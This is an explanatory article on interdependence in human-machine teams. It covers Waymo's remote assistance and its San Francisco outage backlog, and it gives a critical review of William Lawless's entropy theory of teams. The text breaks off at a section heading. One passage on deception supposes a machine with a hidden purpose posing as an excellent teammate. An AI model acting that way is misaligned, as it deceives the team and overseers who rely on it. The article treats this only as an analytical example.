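# Interdependence and vulnerability in human-machine teams

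## What interdependence means between people and machines

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines with some autonomy, working on a shared task in which each relies on the other. Flight crews work this way with autopilots, and disaster responders with drones. Researchers disagree about whether "team" is the right word for such a group. This mutual reliance, or interdependence, lets people and machines do work that neither could do alone, but it also creates new ways to fail. The study of interdependence draws on organisation theory, social psychology, robotics and safety engineering.

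A self-driving taxi whose software can request human help is an everyday example. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, has about 3,000 cars and about 70 people on duty worldwide at any time to answer their requests, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Suppose a car comes to a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. Its software sends a remote agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent looks at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D image of what the software has detected, rewinds the pictures if necessary, and replies. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The software checks the reply against current conditions and keeps control of the car throughout. Most exchanges last seconds. Waymo's reply to Senator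 Edward Markey (2026), who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff, adds that the software usually resolves the question itself before the agent answers.

These are a company's descriptions of its own service, and outsiders cannot check how heavily the cars rely on people. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving vehicles, points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a person performs some of it.

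### Dependence, mutual dependence and interdependence

In *Coactive Design*, a 2014 paper on building robots that work with people, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues define dependence in terms of capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or machine needs to perform an activity competently alone. Whoever lacks part of that capacity in a given context is dependent. The taxi at the cones is dependent because it lacks a piece of knowledge, and it may be independent again a block later. This definition involves no second party, so the taxi would be just as dependent if nobody were on duty.

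In mutual dependence, each party lacks something it needs from the other. The agent, who may be in Arizona or the Philippines, can see the street and move things on it only through the car. Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the relationships through which the parties manage their reliance in a shared activity. Many writers use the word to mean mutual dependence, which Johnson and colleagues find too simple because two parties can need each other and have no way to help each other, like a stuck car and a willing helper with no connection between them. In the taxi service, the relationships include the wording of the questions, the camera feed, the assignment of a free agent and the rule that the software may reject a reply.

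The distinction matters in practice because each such relationship creates new dependencies. In an example from the same paper, a blind person who needs help navigating gets a guide dog, and then needs a means of controlling where the dog leads. Once a taxi's software can send questions, the service needs a working network, enough agents and correct answers.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how a car that relies on remote human help is vulnerable to human error. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children, as the law requires. Its software asked a remote agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student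 Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice; the American accident investigators have not yet determined a cause. Senator Markey's office cites the case to dispute the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. However, Waymo cars had passed other Austin school buses, and the company had announced a recall to update the software a month earlier, so the agent's wrong answer may explain only part of the pattern.

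### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence

Relationships also differ in how closely they bind the parties. In 1967 the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three types of interdependence according to how work passes between the units of an organisation. Waymo's service contains an example of each, though the company does not use his terms.

In pooled interdependence, the parties pass no work to each other, and each contributes separately to the whole. For example, a car may carry a passenger across Phoenix without sending a question while an agent is busy with another car. The service still depends on the work of both the first car and the agent.

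Sequential interdependence is one-way, with one party's output becoming the next party's input. For example, when a human agent checks whether a car is clean, the car supplies the pictures and the agent judges them.

In reciprocal interdependence, each party's step shapes the other's next one. Waymo's letter to Markey describes such an exchange. An agent suggested a route, but the car delayed taking it because the software had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it merge again, and it did. Neither could have planned the whole manoeuvre in advance, which is why this type of interdependence needs the most communication.

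Johnson and colleagues accept that Thompson's types matter for human-machine design but think they are too coarse for close joint work. For example, a colleague's warning to "watch your step" is part of how people rely on each other, even though it gives nobody an output to process. *The Role of Interdependence in the Microfoundations of Organization Design* makes a related criticism from within organisation research. It argues that the standard view still centres on tasks because it dates from a time when managers understood the work almost perfectly, and it adds interdependence of goals and of knowledge.

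### Required and opportunistic dependencies

A required dependency is one the parties need to do the task at all, while an opportunistic dependency only improves how they do it. Designers also call these "hard" and "soft" dependencies. For example, a taxi that has stopped and cannot set off again requires a person to come and fetch it. Many of the remote questions are opportunistic, since Waymo says the software sends them as an extra safety check even when it could confidently proceed. Among people, Johnson and colleagues count progress reports, warnings and remarks about unexpected events as opportunistic help. They suggest that skill in managing such help often separates great teams from good ones, but they offer this as an observation, without measurements.

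The same link can be opportunistic for one purpose and required for another. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck should stay safe even if no remote specialist responds, because it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A reply is therefore optional for the truck's safety, but it may still be necessary for the delivery, and somebody has to deal with a truck parked at the roadside. An operator that considers only each truck's safety could easily provide too few people to respond.

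### Levels of automation

An older approach divides the work between person and machine and gives less attention to how they rely on each other. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of levels of automation, running from a person who does everything to a machine that acts alone. The car industry has its own scale, on which Waymo classes its system as Level 4, meaning that it does all the driving within a restricted area or set of conditions and no driver has to take over. In supervisory control, a closely related idea, a person sets the goals, monitors the machine and intervenes when something goes wrong. Later designers let the level of automation change during the work to suit the situation. Such scales let a buyer or regulator see quickly who does what, but they leave out much of the coordination. A Waymo car is at Level 4 whether seven people or seven hundred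 are on duty to answer it, and Johnson and colleagues argue that assigning tasks cannot by itself account for any significant collaboration. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), people have also misread the levels as implying that human control and machine control must conflict.

### Safety as an emergent property

An emergent property belongs to a whole and arises from how its parts interact, so inspecting the parts one at a time cannot reveal it. Safety engineers regard safety as emergent, and the National Academies similarly hold that a team's performance does not break down into individual performances. A system can therefore do harm even when every part works as its designers specified.

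On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally ask a person for confirmation. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that this cautious procedure had worked in smaller outages. But that day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. The delayed replies added to the congestion.

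An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. If 70 agents each need half a minute per request, together they can handle 140 requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 200, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes a new request joins a queue of 600 and waits more than four minutes. The delay comes only from the increase in simultaneous requests, since the agents work as fast as before and the cars still follow their instructions.

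The city's transport agency described the consequences in a filing to the state regulator, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Waymo had 829 cars in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on without being retrieved. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews and public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, has reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages as cars. SFMTA also warns that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the outage, which would have disrupted traffic even without them.

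Whether every part worked as specified depends on what counts as a part. Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and spoke of an "operational management failure". On that view, the company's planning was a part that failed. Waymo concedes something close to this, explaining that the confirmation procedure dates from its early deployment and that it is now refining the procedure to match its current scale. Even so, a test of one car and one agent would not have exposed the flaw, because it appeared only when many cars needed people at once. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one might mean moving another first, which is difficult for an operator who treats each car as independent.

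### Fitness, vulnerability and adaptation

Fitness is how well a system's structure lets it do its work in its surroundings. A small pool of agents serving a large fleet is a good fit when few cars need help at once, but it was a poor fit during the San Francisco outage.

A vulnerability is a feature of how a team's parts connect that lets a disturbance, an error or an opponent cause a loss. The shared pool of people is a source of fitness because it lets a few people support thousands of cars, but it is also a vulnerability because a surge of requests from one district can delay a car elsewhere.

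Adaptation is change in the people, the machines or their ways of working in response to experience or new demands. Waymo adapted during the outage by pausing the service and directing cars to pull over. Afterwards it began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company described more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems, but declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond. Such changes can also have drawbacks. If cars request fewer confirmations, the queue shortens, but people check fewer decisions.

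Four accounts of interdependence define it and related terms differently. In the entropy account, developed by William Lawless, a fit team uses little energy to hold its own structure together and so has more left for productive work. In the design account of Johnson and colleagues, designers must support reliance by making each party able to see, anticipate and influence what the other does. In the control account, which derives from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, accidents result from commands and interventions that are unsafe in combination, even where each seems reasonable alone. In the resilience account, the danger comes from tight coupling, where connections have so little slack that a disturbance spreads quickly, and from the limits on how far people and machines can adapt.

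The accounts lead to different answers on three questions. The first is whether people and machines do better together than apart. The second is whether backups protect a system or weaken it by adding connections and failing together from a shared cause. The third is whether a system grows safer with experience or more fragile as people come to rely on the machines and safety margins shrink.

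## The entropy account: fit teams spend little energy on their own structure

Team members put effort into dividing up roles, settling disagreements and training newcomers, but this work doesn't itself complete the team's task. William Lawless of Paine College has built a theory of teams around this tradeoff. He assumes that a team has a limited supply of usable energy, so it has less left for its task when it spends more on maintaining its own structure. *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems* (Lawless, 2022) sets out the main version of the theory, which he has revised several times since.

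Lawless expresses the energy a team uses on its own structure as entropy, a word with two related meanings. In thermodynamics, entropy reduces the energy available for useful work. In information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, entropy is uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Lawless uses both meanings, often in the same argument.

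Structural entropy production (SEP) is Lawless's term for the energy a team spends on its own structure, meaning its roles, skills and arrangement of members. Maximum entropy production (MEP) is the greatest productive output the team can reach with the energy left over. On this account, a fit team has low SEP and high MEP. Lawless counts entropy as output because he has in mind systems like storms, which release more energy the harder they run. *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* (Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor, 2023) compares the best teams to the most powerful hurricanes, which have the tightest structure around the smallest eye.

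Lawless uses "interdependence" to mean almost any kind of mutual dependence, including that between teammates, married couples, business rivals, and predators and their prey. That meaning is much broader than the managed relationships that Johnson and colleagues describe. He attributes three effects to interdependence. People in an interdependent relationship see two sides of the same situation, as with the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. Measuring the members one at a time misses what happens between them. Nobody can separate out what each member contributed, which Lawless calls non-factorability.

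### Entropy for independent and dependent parts

Take two parties, A and B, who may be people or machines. S(A) is the entropy of A alone, and S(A,B) is the entropy of the pair. Lawless starts with two statements that he associates with independence:

S(A,B) ≥ S(A), S(B)

S(A,B) = S(A) + S(B)

A pair has at least as much entropy as either member, and if neither member affects the other, the pair's entropy is the sum of the two. A robotaxi crossing Phoenix and a remote agent busy with another car are roughly independent in this way, since knowing what one is doing reveals nothing about the other. Lawless also finds this state in societies that suppress interdependence. The East German secret police, for example, isolated people by making them afraid to confide in each other.

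Members of a team restrict each other's behaviour, so the team has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary. As the members come to act as a unit, Lawless argues, the degrees of freedom fall towards one. The logarithm of one is zero, and he concludes that the structural entropy of a perfect team is zero too. For teams short of perfection he writes:

S(A,B) ≤ S(A) + S(B)

The same inequality, with more terms on the right, covers larger teams. Lawless sees it as the mathematical form of the saying that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. The whole has less entropy than the parts would have separately, and the energy saved goes into the work. He compares this to a salt crystal, in which sodium and chlorine ions have less combined entropy than they had before joining. He also thinks the inequality explains the National Academies' statement that a team's performance does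 not break down into individual performances.

For a team in conflict, he reverses the inequality, so that the whole has at least as much entropy as the sum of its parts. His examples include divorces, hostile mergers and a political candidate who lost ground amid turmoil in her campaign. In the worst cases, a team spends its energy tearing apart its own structure.

### The trade-off between structure and performance

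Lawless joins the two quantities in one relation:

C ≈ ΔSEP · ΔMEP

C is a constant and Δ stands for uncertainty. The formula is modeled on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a particle cannot have both a precise position and a precise momentum. The physicist Niels Bohr extended this idea to human affairs and called it complementarity, a term he took from the psychologist William James. Bohr held, for instance, that a person acting and a person watching the action gather different information. Lawless treats a team's structure and its performance as another complementary pair.

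Lawless concludes from the relation that nobody can fully know a team's structure and its performance at the same time, and that the team can put more of its energy into performance as the uncertainty in SEP falls to a minimum. Lawless and colleagues write that in the best teams, uncertainty about structure goes to zero and uncertainty about performance goes to infinity, and that the reverse happens in the worst teams.

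### Vulnerability as excess structural entropy

In this theory, a vulnerable team has too much SEP and too little MEP. Lawless and colleagues recommend that a human-machine team probe its opponent's structure and watch the response. If the opponent's structural entropy rises or its output falls, the team has found a weak point. Lawless hopes that machines as well as people will learn to recognise these signs.

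A team can also use the same signs to detect its own weaknesses. Companies often respond to a weakness by buying what they lack, as the battery maker Northvolt did when it acquired a firm with technology to extend the range of its batteries. They may also sell an acquisition that has become a burden, as AT&T did with the satellite broadcaster DirecTV. Lawless treats mergers and spin-offs as attempts to bring structural entropy back down.

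His discussion of deception shows a difficulty with the definition. A spy, or a machine with a hidden purpose, must avoid adding to the team's structural entropy and should appear to be an excellent teammate. Lawless and colleagues give the example of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, which led to the deaths of at least ten of the agency's sources. If Ames fitted in as well as the theory requires, the CIA was gravely vulnerable while its structural entropy stayed low.

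Another of Lawless's examples has the same problem. Facebook's advertising business relied on a device identifier that Apple controlled, and Apple announced that apps would have to ask users' permission before using it. This dependence on Apple made Facebook vulnerable before there was any disorder inside the company. Excess SEP may be a symptom of some vulnerabilities, particularly after someone has exploited them, but not all vulnerability can consist of excess SEP.

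### Adaptation as the free replacement of members

Lawless argues that teams adapt mainly by changing who is in them. When a capable newcomer replaces an experienced member, structural entropy rises sharply while the newcomer builds relationships. It falls as the newcomer masters the role, and performance recovers. Because this drop in entropy is the only evidence of a good choice and comes after the choice is made, Lawless and colleagues describe the search for a good fit as trial and error, or even random selection.

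A team can search in this way only if it is free to choose its members. Lawless argues that authoritarian governments force productive teams to hire the relatives and associates of key allies. This secures obedience but fills the teams with redundant members, which lowers the country's productivity. He makes the same argument about top-down companies.

In human-machine teams, adaptation includes retraining or replacing a machine, and sometimes letting it take over from a person. Some fighter jets already recover by themselves when high acceleration makes the pilot pass out. Lawless would consider giving similar powers to an airliner whose copilot intends to crash it, as happened on a Germanwings flight in 2015. He leaves to future work how much authority a machine should have to override a person. He also wants machines to share what they detect, and faults the Uber test car that killed a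 pedestrian in 2018 for not alerting its operator.

When a group faces uncertainty, Lawless prefers debate before an audience to a search for consensus. His main example is a stand-off between two American agencies over tanks of radioactive waste at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. From 2005 to 2011, the Department of Energy proposed plans for closing more tanks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept asking for changes. A citizens' advisory board then publicly demanded that the agencies settle their differences, and the closures soon resumed. Lawless himself had drafted the board's recommendation.

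He models the debate as an electrical circuit, in which the audience supplies the resistance R:

f² + Rf + 1 = 0

With no resistance, the solutions are the imaginary numbers ±i, and the argument oscillates forever. At R = 2 both solutions are −1, which he interprets as a compromise. At R = 3 they are about −0.4 and −2.6, which he interprets as a decision forced by the audience. However, a real circuit settles more slowly when the resistance rises from 2 to 3, whereas the citizens produced what one official called the fastest action of his career, so the circuit could not have predicted the story, although it illustrates it.

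### Testing the inequalities with two coins

Two fair coins are enough to check the entropy inequalities. Each has one bit of entropy. If the coins are independent, the four possible results are equally likely and the pair has two bits.

Suppose a hidden mechanism makes the two coins match 90% of the time. Both coins land heads with probability 0.45 and both land tails with probability 0.45, while the two mixed results each have probability 0.05. Shannon's formula multiplies each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and adds the results. The matching outcomes contribute about 1.04 bits and the mixed ones about 0.43, for a total of about 1.47. If the coins always match, the pair has one bit of entropy, because the first coin reveals the second.

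| Pair | Entropy of the pair | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coins | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Coins that match 90% of the time | about 1.47 bits | 2 bits |
| Coins that always match | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Coins that always land opposite | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two-headed coins | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two fully entangled quantum particles | 0 bits | 2 bits |

For any pair of ordinary objects, the joint entropy is at most the sum of their separate entropies and at least the larger of the two. Lawless uses the first inequality, S(A,B) ≤ S(A) + S(B), for good teams and associates the second, S(A,B) ≥ S(A), S(B), with independence. But both hold equally for good teams, bad teams and strangers, so neither can be used to distinguish them.

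The gap between the pair and the sum does measure dependence. Information theorists call it mutual information, and for the first three pairs in the table it is 0, about 0.53 and 1 bit. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* (2025), a later paper by Lawless, includes the formula but limits it to signals between two telephones. Even this measure cannot distinguish help from harm. Two coins that always land opposite are as dependent as two that always match, and a driver and a steering system that always pull against each other are as dependent as a pair that always agree.

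The reversed inequality for teams in conflict has a more serious problem, because it can hold only when the two sides are equal, which means that the parts are independent. Lawless could mean that quarrelling makes each member more erratic, so the team's entropy rises above its earlier level. That is possible, but it compares a team at two times, while his inequality compares a whole with its parts. He could also mean physical energy, since two people may well waste more of it quarrelling than they would apart. But then the claim that a good team wastes less no longer follows from Shannon's mathematics, and researchers would have to measure the waste.

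The idea of a perfect team with zero entropy also has a problem. Two coins that always match act as a unit with one degree of freedom, but that unit can still land two ways, so its entropy is one bit. An ordinary pair has zero entropy only if each part is completely predictable, like a two-headed coin. A remote agent who gave the same answer to every question would meet this standard but be useless, since a robotaxi's software queries the agent about whether a lane is closed because the answer could be yes or no.

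### What the quantum-like reading is meant to supply

In quantum physics, a whole can have zero entropy while its parts remain uncertain. Two fully entangled particles can each behave like a fair coin even when physicists know everything there is to know about the state of the pair. Erwin Schrödinger wrote in 1935 that the best possible knowledge of a whole need not include the best possible knowledge of its parts. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* applies this idea to teams by setting the joint entropy of an interdependent team to zero.

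Lawless and colleagues call their model "quantum-like" and say that it borrows from quantum mechanics but is not a quantum-mechanical model. The analogy is supposed to explain why observers cannot recover individual contributions from a good team, and why questionnaires given to individuals predict so little about joint work. It also provides the form of the trade-off between structure and performance.

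Ordinary dependence already explains much of this. Someone who examines each linked coin separately finds two fair coins and learns nothing about the 90% match. Lawless and Moskowitz (2025) argue in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams* that data consisting of independent, identically distributed observations cannot recreate a social interaction. Recording both coins together gets around this objection. If a researcher tosses the linked pair a thousand times, each toss of the pair is independent of the one before, but the record of about 900 matches shows the link clearly.

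To show that a team needs quantum mathematics, a researcher would have to find a team with less entropy than one of its parts, and none of Lawless's studies attempts this measurement. Zero entropy would not reliably indicate interdependence, because two unconnected particles have zero joint entropy if each is in a fully known state, and entangled particles disturbed by noise have more than zero. Quantum physics also doesn't support the inequality for teams in conflict, because in quantum physics too, the entropy of the whole never exceeds the sum of the entropies of its parts.

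The trade-off formula also needs more support than an analogy. Lawless and colleagues represent structure and performance by two mathematical operators and assume that the order of applying them changes the result. Physicists can use such operators to calculate a minimum for the product of two uncertainties, but only after specifying the operators, which Lawless and colleagues do not do for any team. The physical relation also sets only a minimum, so a team's structure and output can both be very uncertain. The description of the worst teams therefore does not follow from it.

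### Squeezing, and the step from uncertainty to amount

In recent papers, Lawless calls the trade-off "squeezing". Physicists squeeze light by reducing the noise in one of its properties, which increases the noise in another. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* holds that a team becomes more productive as it squeezes the uncertainty in its structure. Top-down leadership, which Lawless calls command decision-making, squeezes performance instead.

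*Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* (January 2026) sets the constant in the trade-off to 1 and adds a second pair, time and energy. When a team reduces its uncertainty about time, its uncertainty about energy is supposed to grow. Lawless connects this with "flow", the state in which people absorbed in a task lose track of time. His long-term goal is a "tunable" team, whose leader could adjust both the balance between structure and performance and the mental conflict members feel when their beliefs and actions disagree.

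The same paper gives a more conventional model for comparison. It treats each team member as an oscillator with a natural pace of work, a damping term for stress or burnout, and links of varying strength to the others. A leader supplies an outside push through deadlines and rewards. Members can speed each other up or hold each other back. Lawless concedes that this model grossly simplifies real teams, that its values would be very hard to estimate, and that testing it would be difficult. These warnings apply at least as strongly to the quantum-like model, which defines its quantities less concretely.

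Both versions of the trade-off concern uncertainty about SEP and MEP, but the theory's practical advice concerns their amounts. A maintenance crew that spends exactly 40% of every day on meetings and handovers devotes a predictable but large share of its time to its own structure. Another crew's share might vary from 5% to 15%, which is less certain but much smaller. The same confusion affects output, because the 2026 paper defines MEP as amplified uncertainty. A delivery service that completes ten trips one day and 500 the next is not better than one that reliably completes 490, even though its output is more uncertain.

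The budget argument that opens the theory supports a trade-off between the amounts of energy spent on structure and on work, without any quantum analogy. If a team has 100 units of energy a day and spends 20 on structure, 80 remain for work. Halving the energy spent on structure raises that to 90. If the product of the two amounts were constant, however, the same change would double the energy for work to 160, which is more than the team has. The budget and the product formula therefore give different predictions, and only the budget is consistent with the conservation of energy that *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* invokes. The simpler claim that coordination takes energy is plausible without any of the equations.

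### Evidence from firms, armies and pilots

*The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams* (Lawless, 2019) summarises the early studies. One compared the world's top oil companies, on the assumption that redundant workers make a team less interdependent. Companies from freer countries had less redundancy. Exxon and the Chinese company Sinopec produced about the same amount of oil, but Exxon had roughly an eighth as many employees. The 2019 paper dates this comparison to 2017, while the 2022 paper dates it to 2018.

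The difference in staffing is large, but it does not show how many of Sinopec's workers were redundant. A company's headcount also depends on how much work it contracts out and what other businesses it runs, and a government may require it to provide jobs for reasons unrelated to teamwork. Lawless did not observe how the employees worked together.

A similar study of the world's top militaries found that freer nations had fewer military personnel and that redundancy was associated with greater perceived corruption. Lawless concludes that extra members impair a team, although many engineers add redundancy as protection. His conclusion holds only if armies of different sizes have the same mission, which is unlikely when countries face different threats and defend different borders.

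Lawless often supports his view of good teams with findings on scientific teams that Jonathon Cummings presented at a 2015 National Science Foundation workshop. According to Lawless, Cummings found that the best scientific teams were the most interdependent, and that an interdependent team was more productive than the same people working separately. Interdisciplinary teams performed worst, though experience reduced the problem. These findings bear on teams more directly than evidence about oil companies does. They also count against the older advice of the systems theorist Roger Conant, who applied Shannon's theory to organisations and recommended that they minimise interdependence. But Lawless and colleagues call the central finding "anecdotal".

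Cummings also found that teams of up to 13 people did well, and that larger interdependent teams produced more. Lawless therefore argues that a team that has already minimised its structural entropy can increase its output only by adding a member. This is compatible with his objection to redundancy if the new member does something that nobody else does. A researcher would need to decide who is redundant before seeing the results, or they could attribute any success to interdependence and any failure to redundancy.

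The air combat research has a clearer design. In work for Air Force educators in 1992, Lawless analysed the wins and losses of fighter pilots in simulated combat. The amount of specialised combat training predicted who won, but classroom knowledge of air combat did not. The educators disliked this result and repeated the study with questions that favoured classroom education, but again found no support for it. This is useful evidence about how to train pilots but weak evidence about teams, because the pilots flew single-seat aircraft and the study compared individuals.

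Lawless interprets the missing correlation as a sign that knowledge and physical skill are "orthogonal", or at right angles. He applies the same idea to couples and to co-workers with different roles, who are interdependent even though their questionnaire answers do not correlate. But a zero correlation has many simpler explanations. The examination may have tested the wrong things, or all the pilots may have known enough to pass. Correlations cannot test the theory if both a strong correlation and a missing one count as support for it.

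Lawless cites a failure rate of about 50% for mergers and concludes that their outcomes are random, but the rate alone does not establish this. Half the players in decisive chess games lose, even though skill affects who wins. To show randomness, a study would have to find that nothing known about the companies beforehand helps predict success. Lawless takes most of his individual merger examples from news reports, and he chose them to illustrate categories he had already defined.

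*The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* compares Boeing with SpaceX. It reports that Boeing's space business had $5.5 billion of contract income in 2024 and 28,000 employees, while SpaceX had $4.2 billion in 2022 and 13,000 employees. By these figures, SpaceX earned about 1.6 times as much per employee, but the figures come from different years and the companies did different work. The evidence about their internal structure is an anecdote from an engineer, who said SpaceX felt "like a frenzied graduate school", with employees pulled in different directions. Without a measurement, that could just as easily describe high structural entropy.

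A small pilot study on emotion comes closest to measuring energy directly. Its only volunteer read a script in a calm voice and then in an angry one, and used twice as much energy in the angry reading. Lawless and colleagues take this as a hint that quarrels use up a team's energy, although the study did not test a team.

### Evidence from nations

Lawless tested his ideas about vulnerability on Israel and 14 other countries in the Middle East and North Africa. He correlated the countries' patent rankings with their scores on the UN's Human Development Index, which he used as a measure of education, and with indices of freedom, population and corruption. A lower number is a better patent ranking, so a negative correlation with education means that more educated countries tended to rank better.

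Countries with more education, more freedom and less corruption had better patent rankings, with correlations of −0.81, −0.60 and −0.76 respectively. All three correlations were statistically significant, but the correlation with total economic output (−0.17) was not. The education index also includes income and life expectancy, and countries that scored high on it tended to be less corrupt, so the data cannot isolate the effect of schooling. Five countries, including Iraq, Libya and Syria, were excluded because they had no patent ranking.

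Population was the stand-in for redundancy, so it provided the most direct test of the theory's claim about team structure. Larger countries ranked slightly worse, but the correlation was 0.28 and not significant. Lawless writes that the result agrees with his hypothesis. With only 15 countries, it is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.69, so it does not show whether the relationship is positive or negative. Population is also a poor measure of redundancy, since a large country may simply have more teams.

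The 2025 paper covers 12 countries, most of them in or near armed conflict, and finds that human development is higher in freer, richer and less corrupt countries. Lawless then calculates the advantages of interdependence on five measures. Their average, 5.68, is close to his estimate of the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian soldiers killed, and their sum, 28.39, falls within his estimated range for the ratio of Hamas to Israeli soldiers killed. But the sum is just five times the average, and the theory doesn't explain why the average should match one war and the sum the other. Lawless also warns that the casualty data may be unreliable.

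*Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* adds two field studies. The first compares average income, freedom and military power across nations, and reports advantages for freer nations but none for command systems or military strength. Many things besides team structure make free countries rich, and a comparison of averages cannot separate their effects.

The second field study tests the hypothesis that freely organised businesses are quicker than those under command, and that their speed brings greater intensity of energy. It uses figures for what Lawless lists as the ten largest economies, and measures time by the number of days needed to start a business, from a World Bank series that ended in 2021. Businesses started faster in countries with higher incomes (an absolute correlation of 0.75), less perceived corruption (0.71) and more innovation (0.66), and these results were significant.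 The hypothesis, however, concerns freedom and energy. Time had an absolute correlation of only 0.23 with freedom and 0.53 with energy use per person. Neither was significant, but Lawless still counts the hypothesis as supported.

The paper acknowledges that data "remain a problem" and that prediction is still poor. It also notes that machines currently lack the embodied intelligence that human interdependence depends on, because a fighter jet that rescues its pilot cannot explain afterward why it acted.

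### What firms and nations can show about human-machine teams

None of these data sets records what a machine teammate did. Lawless explains that the 2025 paper concentrates on people because no adequate science of human interdependence exists yet. He argues that a principle general enough to cover marriages, companies and nations should cover machines too.

That extends the result a long way. Free countries may have more patents without having better-organised teams, since differences between countries often don't appear between the groups inside them. Lawless insists that data on individuals cannot explain teams, and by the same reasoning, neither can data on whole nations. Machines also add and save work in ways that no national statistic reflects. For instance, a software update can change thousands of vehicles overnight, while each new remote agent needs separate training.

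A robotaxi company could test the theory directly by recording how much of its agents' time and its cars' waiting time goes on coordination, and comparing that with completed journeys. It could do this for teams of different sizes, before and after a change in personnel or software. If the time spent on coordination rose before performance fell, the theory would offer a useful warning. Lawless lists measures for structure and performance among his plans for future research, so the theory does not yet include an agreed way to measure either.

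The San Francisco power cut suggests what the test might find. In Lawless's terms, SEP rose as requests to Waymo's remote staff piled up, and MEP fell as cars stalled, which is what he would expect in a vulnerable system. Before the power cut, however, the small remote staff would have counted as a sign of fitness under the theory, because so few people add little to SEP.

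## The design account: reliance has to be supported by what each party can see, predict and direct

The design account treats coordination as part of a team's task, and holds that engineers must plan for it when they decide what a machine should be able to do. In Lawless's theory, by contrast, coordination takes energy away from the task. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *The fundamental principle of coactive design*, argue for coactive design, in which designers work out how people and machines could rely on each other in a given situation and then give the machine abilities to match. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, find that engineers usually automate what the technology allows instead, and leave people to fill the gaps.

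### Joint activity and common ground

Coactive design builds on joint activity theory, which Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich developed in the 2000s from Herbert Clark's work on language. In a joint activity, the parties carry out a sustained series of actions, and what each one does depends on what the other does. Clark compared playing a piece of music alone with playing it as a duet. A pianist may play the same notes in both cases, but in the duet she also has to listen to her partner, match the tempo and adjust when one of them makes a mistake.

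This extra work rests on common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions the parties share. According to *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* (2016), people learn to establish common ground through a lifetime of dealing with others, while a robot can do so only if engineers give it the means. What counts as relevant depends on how the parties rely on each other. A remote agent who helps a robotaxi merge needs to know whether the software has detected an approaching cyclist, but not what music the passenger has chosen.

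The parties also accept an obligation to coordinate, which means giving up some independence. A pianist who ignores her partner's tempo gains independence but makes the duet worse. In 2004 Klein and colleagues listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player". These included revealing a machine's intentions, directing the machine, managing people's attention and limiting the effort that joint activity takes. Johnson and colleagues later grouped most of the challenges under three properties that engineers can design for: observability, predictability and directability.

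### How one dependency leads to another

The capacity a party lacks may be a resource rather than a skill. A robot may know where the refrigerator is and how to open it but still be unable to fetch a can of soda because its battery is low or somebody wants the can within 30 seconds.

Each relationship between the parties has a reason and a remedy. The reason may be a missing capacity, or a rule, as when a robot can open a door but needs permission. The remedy is whatever the designer provides to address that reason. For the blind person in the earlier example, the remedy is the guide dog. This introduces a new need, to control the dog, which requires its own remedy, such as a harness and a set of commands. Both the person and the dog then need training.

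Johnson and colleagues tell designers to repeat the analysis after each change, because a new mechanism can add, remove or alter other relationships. A designer who considers only the original problem will therefore underestimate the work.

The two sides of a relationship also have to fit together, since one party can give only support that the other can use. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a railway engine and a cargo car, whose coupling must fit at both ends and bear the load. The engine could move without the car and relies on it only because their joint activity is to move cargo. By the same reasoning, a robot supports no one if it sends warnings to a screen nobody watches.

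### Observability, predictability and directability

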